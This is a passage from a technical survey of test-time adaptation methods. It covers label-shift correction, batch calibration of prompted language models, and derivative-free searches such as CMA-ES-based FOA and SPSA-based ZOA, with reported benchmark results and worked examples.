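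| Change in class frequencies | No adaptation | Whole history | Last 100 | Last 1,000 | Last 10,000 | Gradient descent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradual, from dogs to cats | 11.6% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Alternating, period 100 | 11.6% | 10.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Alternating, period 1,000 | 11.6% | 10.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Alternating, period 10,000 | 11.6% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
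| Real changes in paper subjects | 27.2% | 25.6% | 30.1% | 26.1% | 25.9% | 25.7% |

A window much shorter than the period worked best on the alternating streams. A window equal to the period worked worst because it still reflected the previous phase after each change. On the real papers, the shortest window did more harm than good. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent as the most reliable choice. They prove that, if the loss is convex in the class weights, gradient descent's average error approaches that of the best fixed set of weights.

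A fixed set of weights is a modest standard when frequencies keep changing. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, compare their method with a classifier that knows the true frequencies $q_t$ at every step. Over $T$ steps, the total extra loss, known as dynamic regret, is at most of order

$$T^{2/3}V^{1/3}+\sqrt{T},\qquad V=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert q_t-q_{t-1}\rVert_1,$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the classifier and the number of classes. If the frequencies drift only once from one mix to another, $V$ stays fixed as the stream gets longer, and the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero. If they change by a constant amount at every step, it need not. No method can achieve a better rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Baby and colleagues' method treats each single-step estimate as a noisy measurement and combines running averages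 that start at different times, so it does not need to know $V$ in advance.

They also compared reweighting with two methods from *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which retrain the classifier by gradient descent. Reweighting had a lower error on all six datasets under both types of shift in the main comparison. On CIFAR-10 with randomly switching class frequencies, the error was 16% without adaptation, 13–14% with retraining and 10% with reweighting. They deliberately used little held-out labelled data, which favours reweighting, and the retraining methods improved when they had more.

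Averaging the whole history gave an error of 11% in the same test, so the more sophisticated tracking added little. Knowing the true frequencies would have reduced the error to 5.4%. Wu and colleagues' gradient descent did no better than the unadapted model in this test, although it did well in their own experiments.

### When labels and groups shift together

Sometimes the class frequencies stay the same while their relation to another property changes. Sun and colleagues handle this with a method called TTLSA, which applies prior correction to combinations of a label $y$ and a group $z$, such as a diagnosis and the patient's sex. It assumes that inputs with the same label and group keep their distribution, and computes

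$$p_T(y\mid x)\propto\sum_z p_S(y,z\mid x)\,\frac{p_T(y,z)}{p_S(y,z)}.$$

EM estimates the new frequencies $p_T(y,z)$ from unlabelled test data.

Suppose that in the source data 45% of images are low digits in red, 45% are high digits in green, and the other two combinations make up 5% each. A model gives a green digit with an ambiguous shape a 90% probability of being high. In the test data the pattern is reversed, so low green digits make up 45% and high green digits 5%. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of test frequency to source frequency, which is 9 for low green digits and 1/9 for high green digits, raises the probability of a low digit from 10% to 90%. Ordinary prior correction would change nothing, because low and high digits are still equally common.

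Before deployment, the model must learn to predict label and group together, which requires group labels in the training data. Sun and colleagues train it with logit adjustment to keep it from relying too heavily on the correlation between label and group in that data, and then calibrate it. They tested TTLSA on coloured digits and on chest X-rays in which the relation between sex and fluid around the lungs changed. It outperformed both the ordinary model and models that ignore the group, except when label and group were unrelated in the test data. The group then contains no useful information about the label, so ignoring it works equally well.

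TTLSA had mixed results on standard benchmarks. On pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, average accuracy was 95.2% with TTLSA and 93.2% with ordinary training. On online comments, it was 85.0% with TTLSA and 88.0% with ordinary training. The largest group of comments was even more common in the test data than in the training data, which favoured the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues do not expect TTLSA to help with covariate shift that does not come from changes in labels and groups.

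### AdapTable: prior correction for tables

*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies prior correction to tabular data such as medical and financial records, where changes in class frequency often accompany a loss of accuracy. It adds two safeguards against unreliable probabilities.

AdapTable first uses a small extra network to predict a temperature for each row from the model's logits and from how far each column in the batch has moved from its source mean. It then ranks the rows by uncertainty using these temperatures, flattens the probabilities of the least certain quarter, and sharpens those of the most certain quarter.

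The second safeguard is to apply only half of the correction. If $\tilde p$ is the calibrated prediction, the final prediction is

$$\bar p=\tfrac12\left[\tilde p+\operatorname{norm}\left(\tilde p\,\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\right)\right],$$

where "norm" rescales the values to sum to one. In the example at the start of this section, the probability of A would fall from 0.60 to 0.44 instead of 0.27. To estimate $p_T(y)$, AdapTable divides each prediction by the source frequencies, rescales it and averages over the batch, which amounts to a single round of EM starting from equal frequencies. A running estimate from earlier batches contributes 10%.

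The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, for a simple neural network and batches of 64.

| Dataset | No adaptation | TENT | LAME | AdapTable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HELOC, credit applications | 38.2% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 64.5% |
| Voting | 77.3% | 74.9% | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Hospital readmission | 60.2% | 58.3% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 58.1% | 56.3% | 46.7% | 65.4% |
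| Childhood lead exposure | 47.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Diabetes | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% | 68.3% |

AdapTable also raised macro F1 on all six datasets when Kim and colleagues combined it with CatBoost, a decision-tree method that TENT cannot adapt. However, CatBoost's accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 80.4% to 79.6% on the voting data.

The calibrator matters more on some datasets than on others. When it was replaced with Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, macro F1 on HELOC still reached 61.6%, so most of the gain there came from the class frequencies. On the voting data, the same replacement reduced macro F1 to 73.3%, below the unadapted model's score. An idealised version with high confidence in correct predictions and low confidence in wrong ones reached 90.1% on HELOC, but it requires knowing which predictions are correct, and calibration cannot provide that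 information.

### LAME: agreement among similar inputs

Prior correction multiplies a class's probability by the same factor for every input. LAME, the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, gives each input its own factors, based on the predictions for similar inputs in the batch. If $q_i$ contains the model's probabilities for input $i$, LAME looks for new probabilities $\tilde z_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\tilde z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\tilde z_i^{\top}\tilde z_j.$$

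The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to keep the new probabilities near the original ones. The second rewards inputs for having the same label, in proportion to the similarity $w_{ij}$ of their features. LAME starts from the model's predictions and repeats the update

$$\tilde z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\tilde z_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{l}q_{il}\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\tilde z_{jl}\right)}$$

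until the values settle. If the matrix of similarities is positive semi-definite, no update can increase the objective.

Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, and two similar images each have 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the first image's similarity to each of the others is 0.5 and we ignore its similarity to itself, the first update multiplies its probability of A by $e^{0.9}$ and its probability of B by $e^{0.1}$. After normalization, the probability of A rises to 65%, so the prediction changes from B to A.

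LAME works well on ordered streams, where many images in a batch show the same class and the clear ones help to classify the unclear ones. If all the similarities had the same value $w$, LAME would add $w$ times the expected number of images in each class to that class's logit, favouring the classes that are common in the batch. Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics on such streams disfavours those classes.

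On a shuffled stream, moving an image's prediction towards those of its nearest neighbours in the batch offers little benefit and can introduce errors, because the neighbours mostly belong to other classes. With 1,000 equally common classes and batches of 64, only about 6% of images share a class with any other image in the batch.

Boudiaf and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They chose LAME's settings once, on separate validation data, and kept them for seven tests. On the three ordered streams, which included two video datasets, LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, and by as much as 15 on ImageNet-V2. It did not help on shuffled, class-balanced data, where it lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points at worst. Across all seven tests, LAME raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 52.1% to 55.7%, while TENT lowered it to 49.7%. For a vision transformer, LAME raised the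 average from 67.7% to 71.2%, while TENT lowered it to 54.0%. TENT might have done better with settings chosen for each test, but choosing them would require labels.

LAME also needs features that cluster by class. Kim and colleagues found that tabular features often do not, because nearly identical rows can have different labels. On the voting data, LAME reduced macro F1 from 62.2% to 38.0%, even though they had ordered the rows so that those of the same class tended to arrive together.

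### Batch calibration of prompted language models

A language model can classify text if its prompt contains instructions and perhaps a few labelled examples. The wording, the choice of examples and their order can all make one answer more likely regardless of the input. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate this bias from the model's average output on unlabelled inputs and remove it. If $s_c(x)$ is the log-probability of class $c$ for input $x$, the method predicts the class with the largest

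$$s_c(x_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_c(x_j).$$

"Calibration" here means removing a preference for certain classes, and it does not guarantee reliable confidence.

Suppose the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2 for three positive reviews, and −1.8, −2.2 and −2.6 for three negative ones. The model misclassifies the third positive review. The average difference is −1.0, and subtracting it makes all six predictions correct. But if the batch contained only the positive reviews, the average would be 0.2, and subtracting it would cause the model to misclassify the second review too. The method assumes that a nonzero average comes from the prompt, whereas prior correction treats uneven class frequencies as real.

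Zhou and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 13 language tasks with one example per class in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small version and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. About ten unlabelled inputs gave most of the benefit, and a running average can update the correction as more arrive. CLIP's accuracy rose by an average of 12 points on three image tasks, although Zhou and colleagues chose tasks on which an earlier prompting method had produced large gains.

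An older method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias from a meaningless input such as "N/A". This can introduce another bias. In QNLI, one of the tasks, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, and when both are "N/A" it tends to predict a match. Contextual calibration reduced the small model's accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%.

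Batch calibration reduced the large model's accuracy on some tasks, from 73.2% to 70.4% on one paraphrase task and from 82.6% to 79.6% on another. Zhou and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the average, using labelled data to choose the multiplier. In a comparison that used one fixed set of examples, this raised the small model's average accuracy only slightly further, from 74.3% to 75.3%.

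## Searching for an input prompt with an evolution strategy

The methods described so far use a formula to compute a correction from statistics, features or predictions. FOA, the best-known derivative-free search method in test-time adaptation, instead searches for a vision transformer prompt by comparing the losses of many candidates. FOA and several later methods use the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

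### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES uses a Gaussian distribution to describe where good solutions are likely to be. The Gaussian has a mean $m$, a step size $\tau$ that sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that sets its shape. In each round, the algorithm

1. draws $K$ candidates, $p_k=m+\tau\epsilon_k$, with each $\epsilon_k$ drawn from $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$;
2. computes the loss of every candidate and ranks them;
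3. moves the mean to a weighted average of the best candidates;
4. stretches the Gaussian along the directions in which those candidates lay, and adjusts the step size.

Suppose the loss is $(p_1-3)^2+p_2^2$, which the algorithm can evaluate but not differentiate, and the mean starts at $(0,0)$. The first four candidates are $(1,0)$, $(-1,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with losses of 4, 17, 2 and 10. Averaging the best two moves the mean to $(1.5,-0.5)$, which lowers the loss at the mean from 9 to 2.5. The squared steps from the old mean to these two candidates average 2.5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so the next Gaussian is wider along the first axis, where most of the remaining distance to the minimum lies.

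The number of dimensions limits the method. With $d$ adjustable numbers, the covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, and a few dozen candidates per round provide little information about most of them.

*Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) used CMA-ES to tune a prompt for language models that users can reach only through an interface. It kept the search small by relying on earlier evidence that a few hundred well-chosen dimensions can be enough to adapt a large language model to a task. In a similar setting with CLIP, *Black-Box Tuning of Vision-Language Models with Effective Gradient Approximation* (2023) gave CMA-ES and two gradient-estimation methods ten queries per step. CMA-ES converged faster, but its results fluctuated late in training. Both papers tuned prompts on labelled examples collected in advance, but there are no labels at test time, so the search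 needs a different loss.

### FOA step by step

FOA inserts three extra vectors before the first layer of a vision transformer. For ViT-Base, each has 768 dimensions, so the search covers 2,304 numbers. Before deployment, Niu and colleagues pass unlabelled source images through the model without a prompt and record the mean $\mu_i^S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^S$ of the class token after each layer $i$. About 32 images are enough. For each batch of 64 test images, FOA then

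1. draws 28 candidate prompts from the current Gaussian;
2. runs the whole batch through the model once with each candidate;
3. applies activation shifting to the final features;
4. computes the loss of each candidate;
5. updates the Gaussian from the ranking;
6. outputs the predictions made with the best candidate.

The loss adds the prediction entropy $H(x)$ of the images to the mismatch between test and source statistics:

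$$L(p)=\sum_{x}H(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\Bigl(\lVert\mu_i-\mu_i^S\rVert_2+\lVert\sigma_i-\sigma_i^S\rVert_2\Bigr).$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ come from the current batch with the candidate prompt in place, and $\lambda$ is 0.4 in most of the experiments.

The search tests all 28 candidates on the same images, so a hard batch does not distort their ranking. It runs only one round per batch and carries the Gaussian over to the next. A pass through 50,000 images gives about 22,000 candidates, but the covariance matrix has 2.7 million distinct entries, so the search can learn only roughly how the loss varies.

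### Why each part is needed

The table shows average results for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Loss used in the search | Activation shifting | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No search | No | 55.5% | 10.5 |
| Entropy | No | 44.9% | 36.8 |
| Statistics mismatch | No | 63.4% | 9.4 |
| Statistics mismatch | Yes | 63.8% | 9.9 |
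| Both | No | 65.4% | 3.3 |
| Both | Yes | 66.3% | 3.2 |

Minimizing entropy alone made the model worse than no adaptation. A prompt that makes the model confidently wrong also produces low-entropy predictions, and the large calibration error suggests that the search found such prompts. Penalizing the statistics mismatch rules out many of these prompts, because a prompt that pushes every image towards one class also moves the class token away from its usual mean and spread.

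Once the mismatch term is in place, adding the entropy term improves both accuracy and calibration. One reason may be that the unadapted model is sometimes underconfident. In fog, it was right 65.7% of the time with a calibration error of 49.2 points. Overconfidence could not produce so large an error, because average confidence would have to exceed 100%, so raising confidence is the right correction in that case.

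The prompt keeps the search small enough for CMA-ES to work. When Niu and colleagues instead used CMA-ES to adjust the roughly 38,000 scales and shifts in ViT-Base's normalisation layers, accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Gradient descent worked well on the same parameters with the same loss, so the loss did not cause the failure.

FOA also improved accuracy on other shifts, from 59.5% to 63.8% on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and from 44.9% to 49.9% on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, whose images resemble the source data, accuracy stayed at 75.4%. With quantised models, FOA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 54.1% to 63.5% at 8 bits and from 47.7% to 55.8% at 6 bits.

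In these experiments, the source statistics came from the ImageNet validation set, which contains the clean originals of the ImageNet-C images. This overlap probably gives FOA only a small advantage, since it stores only means and standard deviations, and computing them from only 32 images gave similar accuracy.

### When the batch statistics mislead the search

The mismatch term assumes a batch has the same statistics as the source data once the prompt has corrected the shift. A batch from one class breaks this assumption. FOA's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.1% when the images arrived in class order, and to 62.0% when all 15 corruptions were mixed. Both are still well above the unadapted model's 55.5%.

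Using a running average of the test statistics in FOA's loss can lower accuracy, although it helps PEA, which aligns features at every block. Suppose the source mean is 0, the running mean is 2, and the current batch has a weight of 10%. To bring the average back to 0, the prompt would have to move the batch mean to −18, far past the correct value. With this weight, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell to 47.8%, below the unadapted model's 59.5%. Activation shifting avoids this problem because it subtracts the running mean directly.

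### Number of candidates and single images

Every additional candidate costs another forward pass for each image, so the number of candidates largely determines the cost of FOA.

| Candidates per batch | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 59.6% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 60.9% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 62.7% | 4.6 |
| 28 | 66.3% | 3.2 |

Activation shifting alone reaches 59.1% with a single forward pass, so a search with two candidates adds only half a point. On Gaussian noise, accuracy levelled off above about 15 candidates. Other settings mattered less. Accuracy on the same corruption stayed between 61.1% and 61.8% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.1 to 1.0, and using between one and ten prompt vectors also made little difference.

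A single image has no spread to compare with the source data, so when images arrive one at a time, Niu and colleagues store the images or their features and update the search each time several have arrived. On Gaussian noise, accuracy was 62.1% with an update after every four images and 61.5% with one after every 64, compared with 56.8% for the unadapted model. Frequent updates may do slightly better because they allow more rounds of search over the same stream.

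### Why prompts work less well in convolutional networks

A convolutional network has no input sequence to extend, so for a ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues used a small adjustable convolution to turn each image into a pattern of the same size, which they added to the image. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 3.0% to 22.6%, compared with 16.0% from recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics and 29.4% from TENT.

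They attribute the gap to convolution being local. Each operation combines only neighbouring pixels, so a change at the input has limited influence on the whole network. In a transformer, attention gives every image patch access to the prompt in every layer. Results on VisionMamba, another network that processes image patches as a sequence, fit this explanation. FOA raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.9% to 49.6%, about the same as TENT's 49.2%.

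### Searching a projection of the normalisation weights

Even in transformers, a prompt may be a poor choice of what to adjust. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Cygert and Masana, 2026) compared adjusting three prompt vectors with adjusting the normalisation layers of a ViT-Base, using the true labels of ImageNet-C to train each under ideal conditions. Adjusting the normalisation layers gave better results at every learning rate tested.

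Their method, PACE, makes CMA-ES work on these layers by searching a smaller space. It adjusts 24,576 scales and shifts, written together as $\theta$, by setting

$$\theta=\theta_0+Av,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the original values, $v$ has 2,304 numbers, and $A$ is a fixed random matrix. CMA-ES searches only over $v$, with FOA's loss and 28 candidates. A structured version of $A$ takes up 0.5 MB instead of 216 MB.

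This can work only if good solutions lie close to the smaller space. As evidence, Sójka and colleagues collected 11,729 gradients from all the corruptions and found that 566 directions accounted for 90% of their variance. But using the main gradient directions instead of random ones lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 64.8%. The loss curves sharply along some of the gradient directions and hardly at all along others, so no single step size suits them all. On pixelated images, the sharpest curvature along the gradient directions was 710 times the weakest, compared with 1.6 times for the random projection.

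PACE also saves time by stopping the search when the mean of the Gaussian has nearly settled:

$$\frac{\lVert m_t-m_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert m_{t-1}\rVert}<0.045.$$

PACE then fixes the weights at the current mean and needs only one forward pass per image. If the statistics of the first layer change enough to suggest a new domain, PACE stores the old mean in a bank of up to 30 vectors. It then starts a new search from the stored vector with the lowest loss on the current batch.

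The table shows the effect of each part when all the ImageNet-C corruptions follow one another. FOA's accuracy is lower here than in the original experiments.

| Method | Accuracy | Run time in hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| FOA | 65.0% | 11.6 |
| Projected search | 66.1% | 10.3 |
| Projected search with bank | 67.2% | 10.3 |
| Projected search with stopping | 66.3% | 5.4 |
| PACE, with both | 67.0% | 5.4 |

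PACE halved the run time by searching on 50.6% of the batches, and the bank recovered most of the accuracy lost by stopping the search. With an 8-bit model, PACE reached 65.0%. When the full sequence of corruptions repeated, its accuracy rose to 67.9% in the second round and then stayed about the same.

The stopping rule is based on how far the mean moves, not on whether the loss is still falling. If a search started at zero and the mean moved the same distance in the same direction after every batch, the rule would still stop it at the 24th batch. Stopping much earlier lowers accuracy. With a threshold of 0.125, PACE searched on only 4.8% of the batches and accuracy fell to 61.5%. Accuracy also fell, to 63.0%, when the threshold for detecting new domains was so high that PACE missed important changes.

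### Searching separately for each image

FOA and PACE improve their search over many batches, but they lose this benefit if the model must treat every image independently. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested FOA on single images, resetting it after each one. FOA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 54.4%, slightly below the unadapted model's 55.0%.

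Their own method, ELaTTA, reduces the search to 16 numbers and moves it to the end of the network. Before deployment, it finds the 16 directions along which the features of a few source images vary most. Twenty images are enough for ImageNet. If the columns of $V$ contain these directions, ELaTTA replaces the test feature $h$ with

$$h'=h+Vp$$

and uses CMA-ES to find the $p$ with the lowest prediction entropy. The main network runs only once per image, because the candidates differ only in the input to the classifier. Eight rounds with about 12 candidates each therefore add less than 1% to the computation.

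ELaTTA raised accuracy to 57.8% on ImageNet-C. Because it does not depend on a prompt, it also works on a ResNet-50, where it raised accuracy from 12.9% to 15.7%. In a test on spoken keywords, ELaTTA needed only two adjustable numbers and two rounds. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.9% in strong background noise and from 49.7% to 57.2% in the strongest. On a ZYNQ-7020, a small chip for embedded devices, ELaTTA raised keyword accuracy from 54.6% to 56.3%.

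Limiting the search to a few directions limits both the damage and the repair. If corruption moves a feature by $\xi$, split into a part $\xi_\parallel$ within the 16 directions and a part $\xi_\perp$ outside them, the remaining squared error is

$$\lVert\xi_\parallel+Vp\rVert^2+\lVert\xi_\perp\rVert^2.$$

No choice of $p$ can change the second term, and nothing guarantees that the $p$ with the lowest entropy will reduce the first.

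ELaTTA takes its final answer from the single candidate with the lowest entropy, even though Luo and colleagues argue that CMA-ES avoids the usual weakness of entropy by looking for a whole neighbourhood of confident predictions instead of a single point. The results also depend heavily on stopping in time and on the number of directions. With ten rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 52.4%, below that of the unadapted model. With eight directions instead of 16, it fell to 51.4%. A user without labels would have no direct way to find the settings that work.

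### Prompts for vision-language models

Meng, Cui and colleagues (2025) apply the search to CLIP in *Black-Box Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (B2TPT), adjusting one prompt for the text encoder and another for the image encoder. They search over a few hundred numbers, which fixed matrices expand into eight text vectors and five image vectors. For each batch of 32 images, CMA-ES runs four rounds with 30 candidates each, so the model processes the batch about 120 times.

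The loss uses pseudo-labels instead of source statistics. In the first three rounds, B2TPT favours prompts whose predictions agree with those of the original CLIP. In the last round, if the two predictions differ, it uses the more confident one as the label.

Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.9% on the ten specialised datasets, and from 59.1% to 63.7% on ImageNet and its four natural variants. The gradient-based method TPT scored 65.1% on the specialised datasets and 62.4% on ImageNet and its variants. In a test on four datasets, most of the gain came from CLIP's own labels, which raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 63.9%. Using the more confident label in the last round raised it to 64.8%.

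Imitating CLIP's predictions can improve on them, probably because all 32 images share the same prompts, which can fit a pattern common to most of the labels more easily than scattered errors. If CLIP made the same mistake throughout a batch, the prompts would fit that mistake too.

Meng and colleagues describe B2TPT as black-box, but *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) classifies it as "gray-box". The method has to insert vectors into both encoders, whereas an ordinary interface accepts only text and images.

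### Shifting speech features

Speech recognition models combine convolutional layers, which process short stretches of sound, with a transformer that covers the whole utterance. In *E-BATS*, Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) compared the features of clean and noisy speech after the convolutional layers and found that the mean shifted up to 7.8 times as much as the covariance. E-BATS therefore searches for one vector and adds it to the features of every time frame. This resembles activation shifting but happens before the transformer.

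E-BATS adapts to one utterance at a time, with 50 candidates in each round of CMA-ES. Its loss has three parts:

- the entropy of the predictions, leaving out frames labelled as blank, which means that no letter is assigned;
- the distance between the utterance's mean features and the source means at each transformer layer;
- a similar comparison for each letter, based on pseudo-labels, with less weight when the first two parts are large.

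After each utterance, E-BATS updates a running average of the Gaussian's parameters and starts the next search from it.

The table gives word error rates for Wav2Vec2, a speech model trained on recordings of audiobooks.

| Test data | No adaptation | FOA | E-BATS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audiobooks with added Gaussian noise | 28.2% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| CHiME-3: speech in buses, cafés and streets | 34.2% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
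| TED talks | 13.2% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Common Voice: varied accents and microphones | 36.8% | 38.2% | 30.6% |

Where Dong and colleagues made the change mattered greatly. When they attached prompt vectors to the transformer's input sequence instead, the error on CHiME-3 stayed at 34.2%.

Entropy alone was again unreliable, because a model can reach low entropy by labelling every frame as blank or as the same letter. On a stream that changed between noisy places, with no running average, adding the utterance means to the entropy loss cut the error from 49.6% to 25.5%. In steady conditions with the running average, entropy alone did almost as well as the full loss (24.5% error compared with 24.0%). Carrying the search forward also helped on the changing stream, where the error was 24.3% with the running average and 26.5% with a reset after every utterance.

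The gains were smaller with HuBERT, a larger and more accurate model. E-BATS reduced HuBERT's error on CHiME-3 from 16.5% to 14.0% but raised its error on TED talks from 9.1% to 9.3%. The repeated rounds of search also delay each transcription, which Dong and colleagues consider a problem for applications that need an immediate response.

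## Estimating an update direction from two forward passes

CMA-ES ranks its candidates by loss but ignores how far apart the losses are, so a ranking of two candidates shows only which one is better. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall introduced in 1992, is a form of derivative-free search, also called zeroth-order optimisation. It uses the size of the difference between the two losses as well, to estimate the gradient.

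### Simultaneous perturbation

SPSA changes all the parameters $\theta$ at once, in a random direction $z$ whose entries are, for example, $+1$ or $-1$. With a small step $\mu$, the one-sided version compares the new loss with the current one:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\mu z)-L(\theta)}{\mu}\,z.$$

The two-sided version compares steps in opposite directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\mu z)-L(\theta-\mu z)}{2\mu}\,z.$$

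Multiplying the estimated slope by $z$ gives $\hat g$, an estimate of the gradient for every parameter. The update is then $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\hat g$, as in gradient descent. The two-sided version is more accurate because the main error from the curvature of the loss cancels out.

Consider again the loss $(p_1-3)^2+p_2^2$, whose true gradient at $(0,0)$ is $(-6,0)$. With $z=(1,1)$ and $\mu=0.1$, the loss is 8.42 at $(0.1,0.1)$ and 9.62 at $(-0.1,-0.1)$. The two-sided slope is $(8.42-9.62)/0.2=-6$, so the estimate is $(-6,-6)$. The one-sided version gives $(-5.8,-5.8)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two-sided update moves the parameters to $(0.6,0.6)$ and lowers the loss from 9 to 6.12, even though it moves the second parameter away from its best value of 0. The direction $(1,-1)$ would have given $(-6,6)$, and averaging that with $(-6,-6)$ gives the true gradient.

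### Why noise grows with dimension

A single estimate lies along the random direction, so one number scales the change in every parameter. If that direction has $d$ entries of $\pm1$ and the true gradient is $g$, the squared length of the estimate is $d\lVert g\rVert^2$ on average. The component along $g$ does not grow with $d$, and the rest is noise. The cosine similarity between one estimate and the true gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.7 for two parameters but 0.005 for the 38,000 or so scales and shifts in ViT-Base's normalisation layers. *ZOTTA* found similarities close to zero for gradient estimates over all of these parameters.

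Averaging over $k$ directions divides the variance by $k$, but each two-sided estimate takes two forward passes. The approach is workable because the loss may curve strongly in only a few directions, so that noise in the flat ones does little harm. *FOZO* assumes this in a convergence bound that depends on the number of strongly curved directions instead of the number of parameters. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this assumption in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*. When they adapted a small module inside ViT-Base to Gaussian noise, 20 directions accounted for more than 96% of the curvature.

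### ZOA: stored adjustments for quantised models

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, used SPSA to adapt models that do not support backpropagation. They argue that such models also suffer more from distribution shift. In a linear model with weights between $-a$ and $a$, rounding to $n$ bits gives each weight an error with variance

$$\frac{a^2}{3(2^n-1)^2}.$$

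These errors act on both the input and any corruption in it, so corruption increases the damage from rounding. Going from 8 bits to 6 multiplies the variance by about 16.

Their method, ZOA, makes one ordinary forward pass, which supplies the prediction, and one perturbed pass. It uses FOA's loss and one-sided SPSA to adjust the normalisation layers. Because two passes give a poor estimate of the gradient, ZOA also reuses what it learned under earlier conditions. It writes the parameters as

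$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_j\alpha_j\Delta_j+\tilde\theta,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the source values, each $\Delta_j$ is a stored adjustment, the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, and $\tilde\theta$ is the new adjustment. Each perturbation changes $\alpha$ and $\tilde\theta$ together, so learning the weights needs no extra pass. When the input statistics suggest a new domain, ZOA stores the current total adjustment. It keeps at most 32, and when it has too many it finds the two most similar and discards the older one.

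Deng and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C ten times in a row without a reset. The table gives average accuracy, and FOA was also limited to two forward passes.

| Quantised model | No adaptation | FOA, round 10 | ZOA, round 1 | ZOA, round 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-Base, 8 bits | 54.2% | 58.2% | 59.7% | 62.8% |
| ViT-Base, 6 bits | 47.7% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| ViT-Base, 4 bits | 48.0% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 53.4% |
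| ResNet-50, 8 bits | 18.3% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 35.0% |

The 4-bit model starts slightly above the 6-bit one because it comes from a different quantisation method. Without stored adjustments, the 8-bit transformer improved only from 59.7% to 60.2% over the ten rounds, so most of the later gain came from reusing them. This test favours reuse because every corruption returns nine times. On the ResNet-50, recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics reached 31.6% with a single pass.

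*Cross-device Collaborative Test-time Adaptation with Zeroth-order Optimization and Model Merging* (Mitsuzumi, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) combines zeroth-order adaptation with merging models from different devices.

### FOZO: shrinking perturbations for prompts

FOZO keeps the model's weights fixed and applies two-sided SPSA to three prompt vectors. A large perturbation explores more widely and can escape a poor solution, but it makes the slope estimate less accurate. FOZO starts with a large perturbation and multiplies its size by 0.9 after each batch, down to a minimum. If the loss rises more than 5% above its running average, FOZO restores the original size. Such a rise may indicate new conditions, but a batch of unusually hard images could also cause it.

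FOZO's own experiments used 5,000 images per corruption and did not reset the model between corruptions. Two passes per image raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.5%, compared with 58.6% for ZOA and 58.1% for FOA. With 28 passes, FOZO reached 62.7%, ZOA 61.8% and FOA 61.3%. In a separate test of FOZO's components, using entropy alone gave 57.3%, matching the source feature statistics as well raised this to 60.1%, and adding the changing step size raised it to 62.7%. Small batches reduced accuracy because they make the feature statistics and the slope noisier. On Gaussian noise, accuracy was 60.9% with batches of four and 62.3% with batches of 32.

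### ZOTTA and CAZO: choosing where to search

ZOTTA reduces the noise by adjusting fewer parameters. To choose them, it passes 64 source images and 64 shifted images through the network and splits their features at each layer into two clusters. If the clusters match the two domains, the shift strongly affects that layer. If each cluster contains both domains equally, the layer's features are similar for both, and ZOTTA freezes the layer. In ViT-Base, it updates layers 3 to 5, which contain about a quarter of the normalisation parameters. The first layer also separates the domains, but updating it lowered accuracy.

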